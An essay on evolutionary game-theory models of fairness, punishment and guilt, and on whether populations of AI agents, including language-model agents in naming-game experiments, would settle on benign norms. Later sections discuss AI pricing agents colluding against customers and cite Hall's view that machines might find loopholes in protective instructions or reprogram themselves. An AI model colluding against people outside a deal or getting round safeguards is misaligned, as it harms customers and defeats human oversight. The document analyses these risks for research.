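Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions of eight, ten online and four in a laboratory. In each session, the software randomly assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority, but participants did not know that there were groups. They played only against members of the other group, so minority members played all 100 rounds and majority members played about 33 each.

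Participants played a demand game over 10 units in which they could choose only 4 or 6. Mohseni and colleagues left out 5 because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to equal splits. Participants received $7 plus their average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds. In a simulation with groups of this size, the majority came out ahead 65% of the time, so even if the effect is real, many sessions could be expected not to show it.

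In the first 20 rounds, the rates at which the two groups chose 4 differed by 2 percentage points. In the last 20 rounds, minority members chose it 69% of the time and majority members 50%. The minority chose 4 more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and by more than 25 points in seven of those. The majority chose it more often by more than 25 points in only one session.

Mohseni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the gap at the end and 0.027 for its growth over the session. Their Bayes factors are 3.4 and 4.1, meaning that the data were three to four times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. They calculate that an experiment of this size would detect an effect as large as the one they found only 58% of the time, and they call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". The 0.04 is the value for a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted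 direction. A two-sided test on the mean and variance they report gives about 0.08. (The session-by-session figures average to a slightly larger gap of 21 points, for which a two-sided test gives just under 0.05.)

The experiment also supports the first half of the mechanism better than the second. Minority members learned to play safe, but majority members still chose 4 half the time at the end, even in some sessions where most of the minority were choosing 4 and choosing 6 would have paid more. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these majority players disliked inequality or risk. Majority members had also played only a third as many games as minority members, so a longer experiment might show whether they would eventually take advantage or whether decency would stop them. Because nobody could choose 5, the experiment can't show how often the effect would overcome people's preference for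 an equal split.

### "Could produce" and "does produce"

Bruner claims to have shown that minorities could lose out because of their size alone, but not that this explains most real cases. O'Connor thinks the effect should be taken seriously because it requires only a difference in group size beyond the preconditions for any unfair convention. She adds that bias and stereotypes remain important explanations. Mohseni and colleagues say that the effect can't explain any particular real inequality on its own, though it may contribute.

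Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, thinks even this gives the models too much credit. Modellers defend them by pointing to their structural similarity to real situations and to experiments, and by saying that they explain how something could have come about. Feiten argues that none of these defences strongly supports the models in their present form.

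The criticism seems right about particular cases, such as the origins of sexism in academic collaboration. Showing that group size matters there would require comparing similar workplaces or disciplines with different proportions of women, and separating the effect of group size from the effects of power and prejudice. The simulations don't do that, and neither does an experiment in which nobody knows that groups exist. The criticism is less convincing against the claim that a minority can lose out without prejudice, because a model in which this happens is enough to establish it.

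Some inequalities can't be due to this effect. Men and women are about equally numerous in most societies, so it can't explain why women do more of the housework. It also can't explain colonial rule or apartheid, in which small minorities dominated much larger populations by force.

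## Do these models explain justice, or only behaviour that looks just?

Someone who says the demand game explains justice might mean that equal division could have become a norm without anybody designing it, that it did become one this way, or that justice requires it. The calculations so far are mainly relevant to the first claim. Skyrms likewise describes his aim as finding out how the social contracts we observe "could have evolved and what alternative contracts are possible". But in 1996 he also called his bargaining model "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice", and critics have judged the model by that claim. Volkov, too, takes modellers to be looking for the real causes of moral behaviour, not an alternative history of it.

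### What an evolutionary explanation needs

D'Arms and colleagues compare two ways of explaining human behaviour by evolution. Evolutionary psychologists propose a specific mental mechanism and test it by predicting something unexpected. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, for example, argued that parents' attachment to a child depends partly on whether the child is their own. They predicted, and then found, that stepfathers are more likely than biological fathers to abuse children, even among men who have lived with the child since birth.

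Skyrms doesn't propose a mechanism, and neither does Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who used computer tournaments to study cooperation. They argue that a strategy which succeeds under many conditions would have emerged by one route or another, so the details are unimportant. D'Arms and colleagues accept that such explanations can be good ones, but suggest that they should be:

- representative, meaning that people often faced situations with the structure of the game while the behaviour was evolving;
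- robust, meaning that the result holds for a variety of starting points and assumptions;
- flexible, meaning that several psychological mechanisms could produce the behaviour, and that the model fits several processes, such as inheritance, imitation and deliberate choice.

Skyrms's model does best on robustness, because with a uniform correlation nearly every starting population ends up dividing equally. But that correlation is plausible mainly for inherited or taught habits, so the model is very robust only if one gives up some of its flexibility.

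Modellers can check robustness by running more simulations, but they need facts about how people lived to judge whether a game is representative. Axelrod's best-known example is the First World War soldiers who often avoided shooting to kill unless the other side had done so first. He treated this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but D'Arms and colleagues doubt that it was one, because it isn't clear what the soldiers would have gained by shooting first.

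### How often does anybody play the demand game?

People rarely hand simultaneous final demands to a referee who keeps the cake if they ask for too much. D'Arms and colleagues see little reason to think that this was more common in the Pleistocene, the period in which humans evolved. They also offer a looser reading, in which the game covers two people who have caught an animal together and may argue until the meat spoils, or fight over it and lose as much as the meat is worth. It also covers people who must agree on shares before they can start a joint project. These situations are reasonably common, but the people in them usually know each other, so a model in which strangers meet at random no longer fits. D'Arms and colleagues add that if the game also describes animals that hunt together, those animals should share their prey equally. They found no studies of this, though the nature documentaries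 they had watched suggested that lions don't.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the other games in Skyrms's book have a similar problem. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma assumes that players meet only once, which almost never happens in small bands, and the ultimatum game assumes that the person making the offer has no reputation to protect. Barrett and colleagues also ask whether children's strategies resemble their parents', which researchers could test because people in experiments don't all act alike.

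Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, thinks that bargaining came too late in history to explain how social life began. When two of our ancestors came across a fruit tree, one was usually strong or quick enough to take what he wanted. A referee would not have helped, because anybody powerful enough to enforce the rules could have taken the fruit himself. People can bargain only once they have mostly stopped settling such conflicts by force, and that change needs its own explanation.

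Kitcher considers the alliances of chimpanzees, bonobos and some baboons. Suppose that three animals with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 compete for fruit, and the stronger side always wins. If each competes alone, the strongest takes everything. If the other two join forces, their combined strength of 7 lets them drive it off, which gives it a reason to look for an ally too. Kitcher expects alliances to grow in this way until large groups compete with their neighbours, while smaller alliances inside each group decide who gets what.

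In such a group, what an animal does in one encounter affects who will want it as a partner later. If a weak animal accepts 2 units out of 10 and is therefore chosen for five hunts, it gets 10 units in total. If it insists on 5 units and is chosen only once, it gets 5. A payoff table for a single division leaves out this difference, which may be most of what the animal stands to gain or lose. Kitcher does not solve his own game, and he doubts that anyone could say precisely how many alliances would form. Modellers could add alliances to Skyrms's simple games one step at a time, or start from the complicated lives of primates and perhaps give up exact answers. Kitcher isn't sure that either approach will work. Skyrms had already written that his book would have been longer if he had known of a good account of how coalitions form.

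In his 1999 reply, Skyrms maintained that the bargaining game has "quite general significance in conditions of social exchange" and matters at least as much to a theory of the social contract as the prisoner's dilemma does. That seems right on the looser reading of the game. The looser reading also makes Kitcher's objection less serious for traders or colleagues, who already live under rules against taking things by force. But for them the model explains how one more norm spread in a society that already had many, not how social life began.

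### What people do in the laboratory

Skyrms also argued in his reply that experiments support evolutionary models over the theory of rational choice. The equal splits that Nydegger and Owen observed in 1974 fit this claim, because rational choice alone doesn't favour an even split. But these results don't show why people ask for half. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may reason that the other player will do whatever they do. If both demands are bound to be the same, half is the best demand for reasons unrelated to fairness. People may also be following a norm of equal sharing that they grew up with.

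Experiments in which participants form their own conventions are a more direct test. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995) studied a symmetric bargaining game, in which the players were in identical positions. Some communities still developed conventions of unequal division. Behaviour was replicable and roughly consistent with the kind of model Skyrms uses, in which bargaining habits change over time.

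Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (1997), in another paper called *On the Origin of Convention*, examined what helps a convention form in a coordination game. Conventions emerged in a single population whose members had labels and between two populations without labels, but two labelled populations worked best. This resembles the models with green and yellow people.

The two kinds of experiment suggest that people have no fixed disposition to split everything in half. They ask for half in some settings and learn to accept less or take more in others, as we would expect if norms depend on how a population is organised and where it started. The experiments are weaker evidence of how existing conventions arose, because those conventions need not have come from the process seen in the laboratory.

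### Would guilt be redundant?

Even if evolution taught people to ask for half, it is debatable how much of justice this would explain. Barrett and colleagues note that many people would not divide a resource equally if one person needed it more or had done more to produce it. Utilitarians, followers of Rawls and libertarians disagree about what justice requires, but none of them thinks it always requires an even split.

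Justice also involves attitudes to what other people do. Kitcher imagines a greedy newcomer in a population of fair players. The newcomer gets nothing and his strategy dies out, but the model gives the others no reason to resent him more than anyone else whose interests conflict with theirs. The model may explain why people behave in ways they call just, but not the "superstructure" of concepts and principles by which they judge one another.

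D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, argued that modellers should first say what they mean by morality. On one plausible conception, morality consists essentially of sanctions, including punishment and feelings of guilt. In the demand game, someone who asks for two thirds among fair players gets nothing. D'Arms argued that this player would not need guilt to correct him, because "recognition of the lost returns should suffice". Since people do feel guilty, he concluded that the model leaves out something essential to morality.

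The objection is strong against the demand game, where greedy people never gain by being greedy towards fair people. It is weaker against evolutionary explanations in general, because cheating is advantageous in many situations. Volkov's example is leaving a café one has never visited before without paying. People who learned only from payoffs would do this whenever they could get away with it, and guilt could explain why most don't. An account of guilt should therefore start from games in which wrongdoing benefits the wrongdoer. According to Volkov, D'Arms himself was optimistic about what evolutionary game theory might achieve.

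Alexander, who built many of these models, was more pessimistic in his 2007 book. People who punish a cheat do so because they are angry and want him to suffer. In a model, strategies spread because of their payoffs, and one can always read a strategy called "punish" as mere behaviour. Such a model may show how people come to act as if they were punishing, but "we want an account of why people really punish."

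Volkov illustrates the worry with an imaginary world in which people recite rules to themselves every morning. One rule is to punish anybody who shares unfairly. Another is to stop sharing if the people around them have stopped and are doing better. These people have no moral feelings and behave as we do only because it benefits them, yet the models describe them as well as they describe us.

### A model of anger

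Volkov begins by asking what it takes to "really punish". Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it makes people inclined to do. Unfair treatment or a threat triggers anger, for instance, and anger inclines people to correct the offender at some loss to both sides. A programmer can write such a definition as a rule. Volkov combines it with epistemic emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. On the combined view, a population is moral if its members have the relevant emotions, even if they don't always act on them.

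To show that this can be modelled, he simulated 200 agents who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a small-world network. Two cooperators get 3 each, two cheats get 2 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Some agents have no emotions. The others lose a further $d$ when somebody cheats them, and may punish the cheat, which lowers their own payoff by 0.5 and the cheat's by 2 but gives them satisfaction worth $v$. The larger $v$ is, the more likely they are to punish. An agent who can feel anger also starts cheating only if the gain is greater than $d$.

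Volkov reports results for two settings. The table shows what a cooperator gets from an encounter with a cheat.

| Setting | No capacity for anger | Angry, punishes | Angry, does not punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 2$, $d = 1$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $v = 1.5$, $d = 0.1$ | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A cheat gets 4 from an angry cooperator who doesn't punish and 2 from one who does, but would have got 3 by cooperating. Cheating such people is therefore a mistake if they punish more than half the time.

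Agents in Volkov's model often copy their neighbours' choices to cooperate or cheat, and more rarely switch between having and lacking the capacity for anger. Volkov ran each setting 100 times for 10,000 rounds. The first setting produced stable mixtures of cooperators with and without that capacity. In the second, cooperators and cheats coexisted, and both could feel anger. Volkov counts the second population as fully moral even though some of its members cheat, but not the first, even though its members cooperate. A ranking based only on behaviour would put the first population above the second.

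The simulation shows that a model can represent the presence of a motive separately from behaviour, which Alexander had doubted. It shows much less about where anger came from. Volkov calls it "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger, because real anger also warns onlookers. He also didn't test whether the results hold under other assumptions. He leaves out what anger feels like because, he argues, evolution can act on a trait only through behaviour. He concedes that this won't satisfy someone who thinks the feeling is the most important part of morality. The model also leaves out guilt, the emotion on which D'Arms based his objection.

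Another difficulty is that agents switch to whichever emotional type is doing better around them, and Volkov's description suggests that the satisfaction of revenge counts towards how well a type is doing. In the table, an angry cooperator who punishes comes out ahead of an unemotional one, but without the satisfaction and the distress she would be worse off by 0.5. Part of anger's success may therefore come from counting a pleasant feeling as a material gain.

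Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* avoids this by separating what people want from what makes their type spread. Two players each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 from a stock of 10. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players value their own share minus a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the two shares. Players act on these preferences, but their type spreads according to the goods they obtain.

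A dislike of inequality can make people better bargainers. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.25 and a player expects her partner to ask for 5 with probability $p$ and for 7.5 otherwise. Asking for 5 gets her $5p$ on average, and asking for 2.5 always gets her 2.5. If she is selfish, she asks for 5 only when $p$ is above 1/2. If she dislikes inequality, a share of 2.5 is worth only 1.875 to her when her partner gets 5 and 1.25 when he gets 7.5, so she asks for 5 whenever $p$ is above 2/7. This makes a partner who keeps testing her more likely to give way.

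In Torsell's model, each player bargains repeatedly with the same partner and learns from the partner's past demands. If the population starts with both fair-minded players and players who are not, the fair-minded type takes over under any rule by which the type that obtains more goods grows faster. This result depends on the learning. In an earlier model by Kim and Lee, in which players did not learn, a dislike of inequality evolved when people knew their partner's type, but not when they were unsure of it. Economists also disagree about how much of real bargaining a dislike of inequality explains. Still, Torsell's fair-minded players value equal shares in themselves, so his model explains a motive as well as behaviour, although the players have no concept of wrongdoing and don't blame anyone.

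### Why a stable norm need not be a just one

If historians and psychologists were to confirm one of these models, they would have explained why people hold certain norms, but not shown that the norms are just. Barrett and colleagues stress that Skyrms isn't trying to justify our moral intuitions, and Skyrms says that an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do."

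Binmore sees a closer connection between fairness and equilibrium. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats social life as a repeated game, which has many equilibria because people can reward or punish each other later for what they do now. A society needs some way of settling on one of these equilibria, and Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to do this. He thinks they share a common structure, in which people ask what they would agree to if they didn't know whose position they would occupy. Rawls used this device, which he called the original position, to work out what justice requires. Binmore regards it as a refined version of something people already do, which may go back to sharing food as insurance against an unlucky hunt.

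On Binmore's account, what a norm recommends also depends on how a culture compares one person's gains with another's. If two people divide twelve sacks of grain and custom counts a chief's sack as worth half a commoner's, equal gains mean eight sacks for the chief and four for the commoner. He expects such standards to adapt until fairness recommends roughly the split that the parties' bargaining power would have given them anyway. That split is the Nash bargaining solution, which Young's theory also predicts.

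Binmore accepts this consequence because he doesn't believe in a standard of justice beyond the norms that people have. He supports reform, but wants reformers to aim for arrangements that would be equilibria and to use people's existing sense of fairness to choose among them. This is hard to accept in the case of the chief and the commoner, because if the chief's power produced the custom for comparing gains, the commoner may reasonably ask why that custom should decide what is fair.

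Vanderschraaf goes further than Skyrms and defends an account of justice as a set of conventions that benefit everyone. The main challenge to this view is the vulnerability objection, which concerns people who can neither benefit nor harm others. In the demand game, even greedy players have a reason to leave something for their partners, because they get nothing if the two demands exceed the cake. If one side could take the cake whatever the other did, it would lose nothing by taking all of it. A convention of leaving the weak with nothing could then last indefinitely, and most people would call it unjust.

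Stability doesn't make a norm just, because whether anyone gains by abandoning it alone depends on what others do, not on whether they ought to do it. Between greens and yellows, both unequal arrangements are as stable as equal division. If stability made norms just, all three would be just wherever they prevailed, and a yellow person who complained would be wrong until enough people agreed with her to change the convention. A large basin of attraction doesn't make a norm just either. In some games, most starting points leave a very small minority with the smaller share, but that doesn't mean the minority deserves less.

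People can also keep a norm stable by terrible means. Skyrms cites experiments in which many people sustain cooperation by paying to punish those who don't contribute to a common project. He adds that people who stoned or burned heretics no doubt also believed they were punishing for the good of the group. Such punishment can sustain a shared irrigation system or a persecution. This is one reason he calls existing social contracts "not altogether admirable", a judgement that would make no sense if a contract were just merely because it lasted.

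Stability still matters to anyone who wants a more just society, because a reform is unlikely to last if people gain by abandoning it. However, stability depends on the payoffs, which people can change. For example, a law that punishes greedy demands can make equal division the only stable arrangement. The models can help people work out which changes would be enough, but people have to decide on other grounds which arrangement to aim for.

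## Why would anyone expect AI populations to settle on benign norms?

Some philosophers and engineers have hoped that artificial agents would come to cooperate and share fairly, much as people may have done, because agents that do so prosper. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall writes, "In a world of autonomous agents who can recognize each other, cooperators can prosper". He thinks that AI systems would evolve a morality like ours if their environment were like ours, but he says it will not be.

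### From tournaments to moral machines

Hall's evidence is Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which experts submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Philipps (1994) reports in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that the simplest program, tit-for-tat, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each per round, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat loses 9 to 12 against a constant cheat, but two tit-for-tat players get 20 each, while two constant cheats get only 10 each.

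This doesn't show that tit-for-tat would take over everywhere. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson points out that the tournaments show only that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, one of infinitely many in the repeated game. It also isn't secure once established. Someone who always cooperates also gets 20 among tit-for-tat players, so nothing keeps such people rare. Once they make up more than 44% of the population, a newly arrived cheat averages more than 20, because he gets 30 from each of them. The title of *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* states the general conclusion.

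Danielson himself wanted more than cooperation for the sake of later rewards, which he regarded as selfishness. For his book Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built simple programs that met only once but could read each other's strategies before moving. Two of them cooperate selectively. A conditional cooperator, an idea of the philosopher David Gauthier, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's own invention, cooperates only with those who would otherwise cheat it, and cheats anyone who would cooperate regardless. With the payoffs above, the player on the left gets:

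| | Meets unconditional cooperator | Meets cheat | Meets conditional cooperator | Meets reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheat | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Danielson showed that moral agents could do better than amoral ones, but the reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the conditional one, and it gains its advantage by exploiting unconditional cooperators. Gauthier called it a "moral monster". Danielson replied that conditional cooperators protect unconditional ones and so keep cheats supplied with victims. If the two kinds of cooperator are equally common, a cheat's average payoff is 2, the same as theirs, and if unconditional cooperators are more common, the cheat does better. Philipps compares Danielson's remedy to killing the rabbits in a field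 to starve the foxes, and concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. The result is also a bad sign for people who would have to rely on the goodwill of machines they cannot punish.

Danielson's later article is more cautious. He writes that early researchers, including himself in his own book, expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible in game theory, and that Binmore and Skyrms had since lowered those expectations. Simulations tended to favour reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism. No system of cooperating programs was yet sophisticated enough to understand harm to humans.

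Others took up the idea as a way to build ethical machines. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, which cites Danielson's book of the same name and Skyrms's 1996 book, compared top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for making machines act as if they were moral agents. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) explains that a top-down designer programs an ethical theory into the machine, while a bottom-up designer creates an environment in which agents explore, learn or evolve, and rewards those that behave well. He mentions the theory that evolution selected cooperation and fairness, and Danielson's simulations of how values emerge. He adds that engineers might need to give only one system a moral education, since they could then copy its software.

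None of these writers promised that the bottom-up route would be enough. Wallach thought that evolution would be slow even in a computer and that success was "open to question". In another article, Wallach (2007) asked how a programmer would specify the survival of the "most moral", and warned that greed may be essential to evolution. In an interview in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Colin Allen said that moral agency combines both kinds of process and that engineers were a long way from building machines that could combine them.

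Luís Moniz Pereira and his colleagues brought evolutionary game theory into machine ethics. Their first simulated populations were made up of agents that followed fixed strategies. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya report that cooperation is more likely to emerge if agents can recognise intentions, make commitments or apologise, and they hope to give such abilities to future robots and swarms. Commitments can help only if someone can enforce them. For example, if an agent that breaks a promise to cooperate must give its victim 1.5 in compensation, its payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would have got by keeping the promise.

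### Does fairness pay for the machines?

The existence of such models is not enough to support the argument that cooperation and fairness will evolve among AI systems because they evolved among us. A benign norm has to be an equilibrium, or agents that abandon it will spread. Equal division is an equilibrium in the demand game, but as the vulnerability objection showed, it would not be if one side could take the whole cake.

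Hall thinks the economic law of comparative advantage would keep people out of that position. Suppose a machine can make eight widgets or four gadgets an hour, while a person can make only one of either. If the person makes eight gadgets and trades them for twelve of the machine's widgets, the person saves four hours and the machine saves half an hour. So even a much more productive machine gains by trading.

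Comparative advantage shows that the person and the machine can both gain from trade, but not how they will divide the gain, which is the problem the demand game models. The person gains from any price above eight widgets, and the machine from any price below sixteen. At twelve they share the gain equally, but at a little over eight the machine keeps nearly all of it. The argument also assumes that the machine can't just take the gadgets, an assumption Kitcher questioned for early humans. Hall himself warns that AI systems may differ in ability far more than people do, and that this could remove the pressure to reciprocate.

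*Morality as Cooperation Part II* makes the stronger claim that the benefits of cooperation will force a group of intelligent agents to derive a moral code. The stag hunt is a counterexample, because intelligence helps hunters see the better equilibrium, but no hunter can reach it alone.

### Designers can choose where to start

A population also has to start in the benign norm's basin of attraction. In the ten-dime game, only 62% of starting points led to equal division, but developers can choose where an AI population starts. Hall notes that children start out selfish and have to grow out of it, while AI systems could start out "nice" and learn selfishness only if they needed it. This seems to be the optimists' strongest point, because no human society could choose its first generation.

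Developers can also give some agents a strategy that never changes. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators can stabilise cooperation, depending on how strongly success drives imitation. They also cite experiments with people. In one, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped people on a network to coordinate. In another, steadfast cooperators sustained cooperation among more selfish players.

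The three-strategy demand game shows how many such agents would be needed. Suppose a share $z$ of the population always demands half and everyone else adapts by the replicator dynamics. The modest-greedy mixture still needs half of the population to be modest, so only $\tfrac12 - z$ can be greedy. An adaptable agent that tries demanding half then averages

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + z\right),$$

which is more than the 1/3 that modest and greedy agents get if $z$ is greater than 1/6. Above that level the mixture is unstable, and fair agents take over from any starting point that includes some adaptable ones. The threshold is the same as for correlated encounters.

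Below the threshold, fair agents earn less than the others. When 10% of agents are permanently fair, they average 0.30 while the others average 0.33. A company would have to keep deploying agents that bargain worse than its competitors' agents until enough other companies joined in.

### What copies change

Who meets whom also matters, since a uniform correlation above 1/6 was enough for equal division. D'Arms and colleagues' objection, that greedy people would avoid one another, is weaker for software, because many agents are copies of one model and their owners may decide whom they deal with. If every company has its agents bargain with their own copies a fifth of the time and with the general population otherwise, greedy copies can't avoid each other, and the correlation of 1/5 exceeds the threshold. If only the companies with fair agents do this, the threshold rises to 1/3, and a correlation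 of 1/5 is no longer enough.

Copies of a model also change together. To end a modest-greedy mixture, 18% of the population must become fair at once, which is very unlikely to happen by accident among many strangers. A company whose model runs a fifth of the agents could make it happen with one update, provided that its agents had been modest about as often as greedy. Stochastic stability was a poor guide to large societies because such shifts took so long, but among AI agents the wait could shrink to the time between two releases.

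The same concentration can destroy a fair norm. If more than a third of the agents are copies of a model that keeps demanding two thirds, fair agents always earn less than modest ones and die out. Han and colleagues point out that models of mixed populations usually treat artificial agents as independent, although agents with the same owner may act together or on behalf of an interest group. They suggest modelling the companies as players too, one level above the agents.

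### Recognition cuts both ways

Tags could undo whatever the designers achieve, just as they made unequal division stable between greens and yellows. AI agents may have many such tags to go by, including which company made an agent, which customer it works for, and whether the other party is human.

The optimists' arguments depend on agents recognising each other. Danielson's cooperators must know a partner's strategy, and Hall expects "self-selecting communities of cahooting AIs" to prosper by seeking out other cooperative agents. An agent that can identify reliable partners can usually also identify groups. Mistakes about group membership protected a 10% minority only if people made them at least 2% of the time, and software that checks a counterpart's digital credentials might hardly ever make such mistakes.

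Speed of learning also matters between groups. In the game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, the faster learners tended to end up with less. A model whose behaviour stays fixed between updates learns more slowly than the people who deal with it every day, however quickly it computes, so the people would be the ones to adapt. This would not hold for systems that adjust to each customer, which might give way to people instead.

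### Who selects, and for what?

AI strategies spread more through developers training and releasing them, and customers choosing them, than through imitation. The replicator equation may still apply, with market share in place of population share, if customers switch products the way proportional imitators switch strategies.

The payoff is then whatever the customer wants, and a customer who is bargaining may want a greedy agent. Hall expects selection to favour whatever leads to more copies, "even if that merely means being useful so people will buy more of them". He also expects corporate AI systems to start out "aggressive, opportunistic, and selfish". Copying could make this worse, since a successful strategy can spread without others having to notice and learn it.

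Developers also select behaviours during training. Han and colleagues describe training on human feedback, in which people's ratings determine which behaviours a model keeps, as a form of cultural selection. This partly answers Wallach's question about the survival of the most moral, because raters can reward honesty or fairness directly, even where neither gives the agent an advantage. But someone must first decide what counts as moral, which the bottom-up route was supposed to leave open. Customers may also prefer different behaviour from raters. If an agent that splits evenly gets 5 out of 10 and a rival averages 5.5, customers who care only about money will switch to the rival, even if raters preferred the first agent.

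The best case for optimism therefore relies less on evolution than Hall does. Developers can start a population in the right basin, make some agents permanently fair, assign partners and test the arrangement before release. Some experiments with learning agents also support optimism. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), agents chose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. Hall also argues that smarter agents will be more honest because crime is less common among people with high IQs. This argument is much weaker, because those people live under laws and police forces that can catch them.

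Even so, the best case depends on developers wanting the same outcome and being able to stick to it when a competitor gains by defecting, so the developers are themselves playing something like a stag hunt.

### Fair to each other, bad for everyone else

Even if all of this worked, the resulting norm could harm people outside the game. *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* (2001) mentions the old observation, found in Plato's *Republic*, that a band of robbers must observe some principles of morality among themselves, but those principles don't protect the travellers they rob.

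Price collusion is the standard economic case. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 2 a unit, and each lets an AI agent set its price. At a price of $p$, customers buy $100 - 10p$ units from the cheaper shop, or half from each if the prices are equal. If the agents compete until the price falls to 2, the shops make no profit. If both charge 6, customers buy 40 units, and each shop makes a profit of 80.

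An agent that charges slightly less than 6 gets nearly all of the 160 for one round, but nothing afterwards if the other agent responds by selling at cost permanently. Colluding is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of another round is above one half. This is the same kind of conditional cooperation that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the two agents treat each other fairly, dividing the profit equally and retaliating only when provoked.

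At a price of 2, customers would buy 80 units and value them at 320 more than they paid. At a price of 6, this gain falls to 80. Of the 240 they lose, 160 goes to the shops, and the other 80 goes to no one because 40 worthwhile sales never happen.

Most of what helps agents cooperate also helps them collude, including meeting repeatedly, recognizing each other and making enforceable commitments. If two competing shops use copies of the same model, the agents may even arrive at the same high price without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, alongside conflict and miscoordination, as a way groups of AI agents can fail. A developer who tested only how well agents cooperate could accidentally select for collusion.

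Hall's own theory of morality allows for this. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he argues that moral codes evolved because they made the societies that held them prosper, for example by making those societies larger or militarily stronger. Such a code can be very good for a society's members but terrible for its neighbours. He nevertheless advises against special instructions to protect people, because machines cleverer than us would find loopholes or reprogram themselves. He wants a universal ethics that is as valuable to the machines as to us. That would be hard to achieve with the shops' agents, because a rule against collusion costs each shop 80 per round and gives it nothing in return.

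People outside the game can still change its payoffs. If a competition authority catches the shops in one round out of ten, a fine of more than 800 each makes collusion unprofitable on average. The authority would have to keep checking, though, because the agents could go back to charging 6 as soon as it stopped.

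## What norms do populations of language-model agents settle on?

The case for expecting benign norms among AI agents rests mostly on models designed to describe people. Researchers have since run experiments with agents built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Each agent is a copy of a language model that reads a description of a game, and often a record of earlier rounds, and replies with a move.

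Some researchers let agents adapt with experience and watch whether a shared norm forms. Others keep each agent's strategy fixed, measure its payoff against the rest, and use the replicator dynamics or a similar rule to calculate which agents would spread. This calculation represents customers or developers dropping the agents that do badly, not agents learning.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

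*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents that change their own behaviour can reach a convention without anyone organising it. The study used three versions of Llama, Meta's open model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main setting, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and both agents in a pair chose a letter from the same list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Researchers call this the naming game and have also used it with people.

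Each agent received the results of its own last five meetings, including its partners' choices. The instructions described a game of 100 rounds with a single partner, so they gave the agent no indication that it belonged to a group.

Apart from the number of options, this is the driving game. If a share $x$ of possible partners will choose a letter, choosing it earns $100x - 50(1-x) = 150x - 50$ on average. This is the driver's payoff of $x$ multiplied by 150, minus 50, and the rescaling doesn't change which option is best. Agents who all choose at random from ten letters match a tenth of the time and lose an average of 35 points per meeting, while agents who all choose the same letter gain 100.

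Populations of every model came to agree on one letter. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly pulled ahead. Three of the models settled on a convention by round 15 (with rounds scaled to population size), while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations also reached agreement when they had up to 200 agents and when agents chose from all 26 letters.

### Why one letter kept winning

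Some letters won more often than others over many runs. In the driving-side model with equal payoffs, the starting mix of choices alone determines which side wins, so each letter should win about equally often if agents start out choosing at random. The clearest evidence of unequal wins comes from games with only two letters, Q and M.

| Model | Chose M with no history | Runs out of 40 that ended on M |
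|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet M won every run with two of the models. The evidence of a bias with Claude is weak, since chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. When Llama 3 was given other pairs of names, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24, which could easily be luck.

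Ashery and colleagues traced the preference through the first three meetings of Llama 3.1 agents. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Agents thus treated the two letters almost alike, and they still chose M 48.7% of the time in the second meeting.

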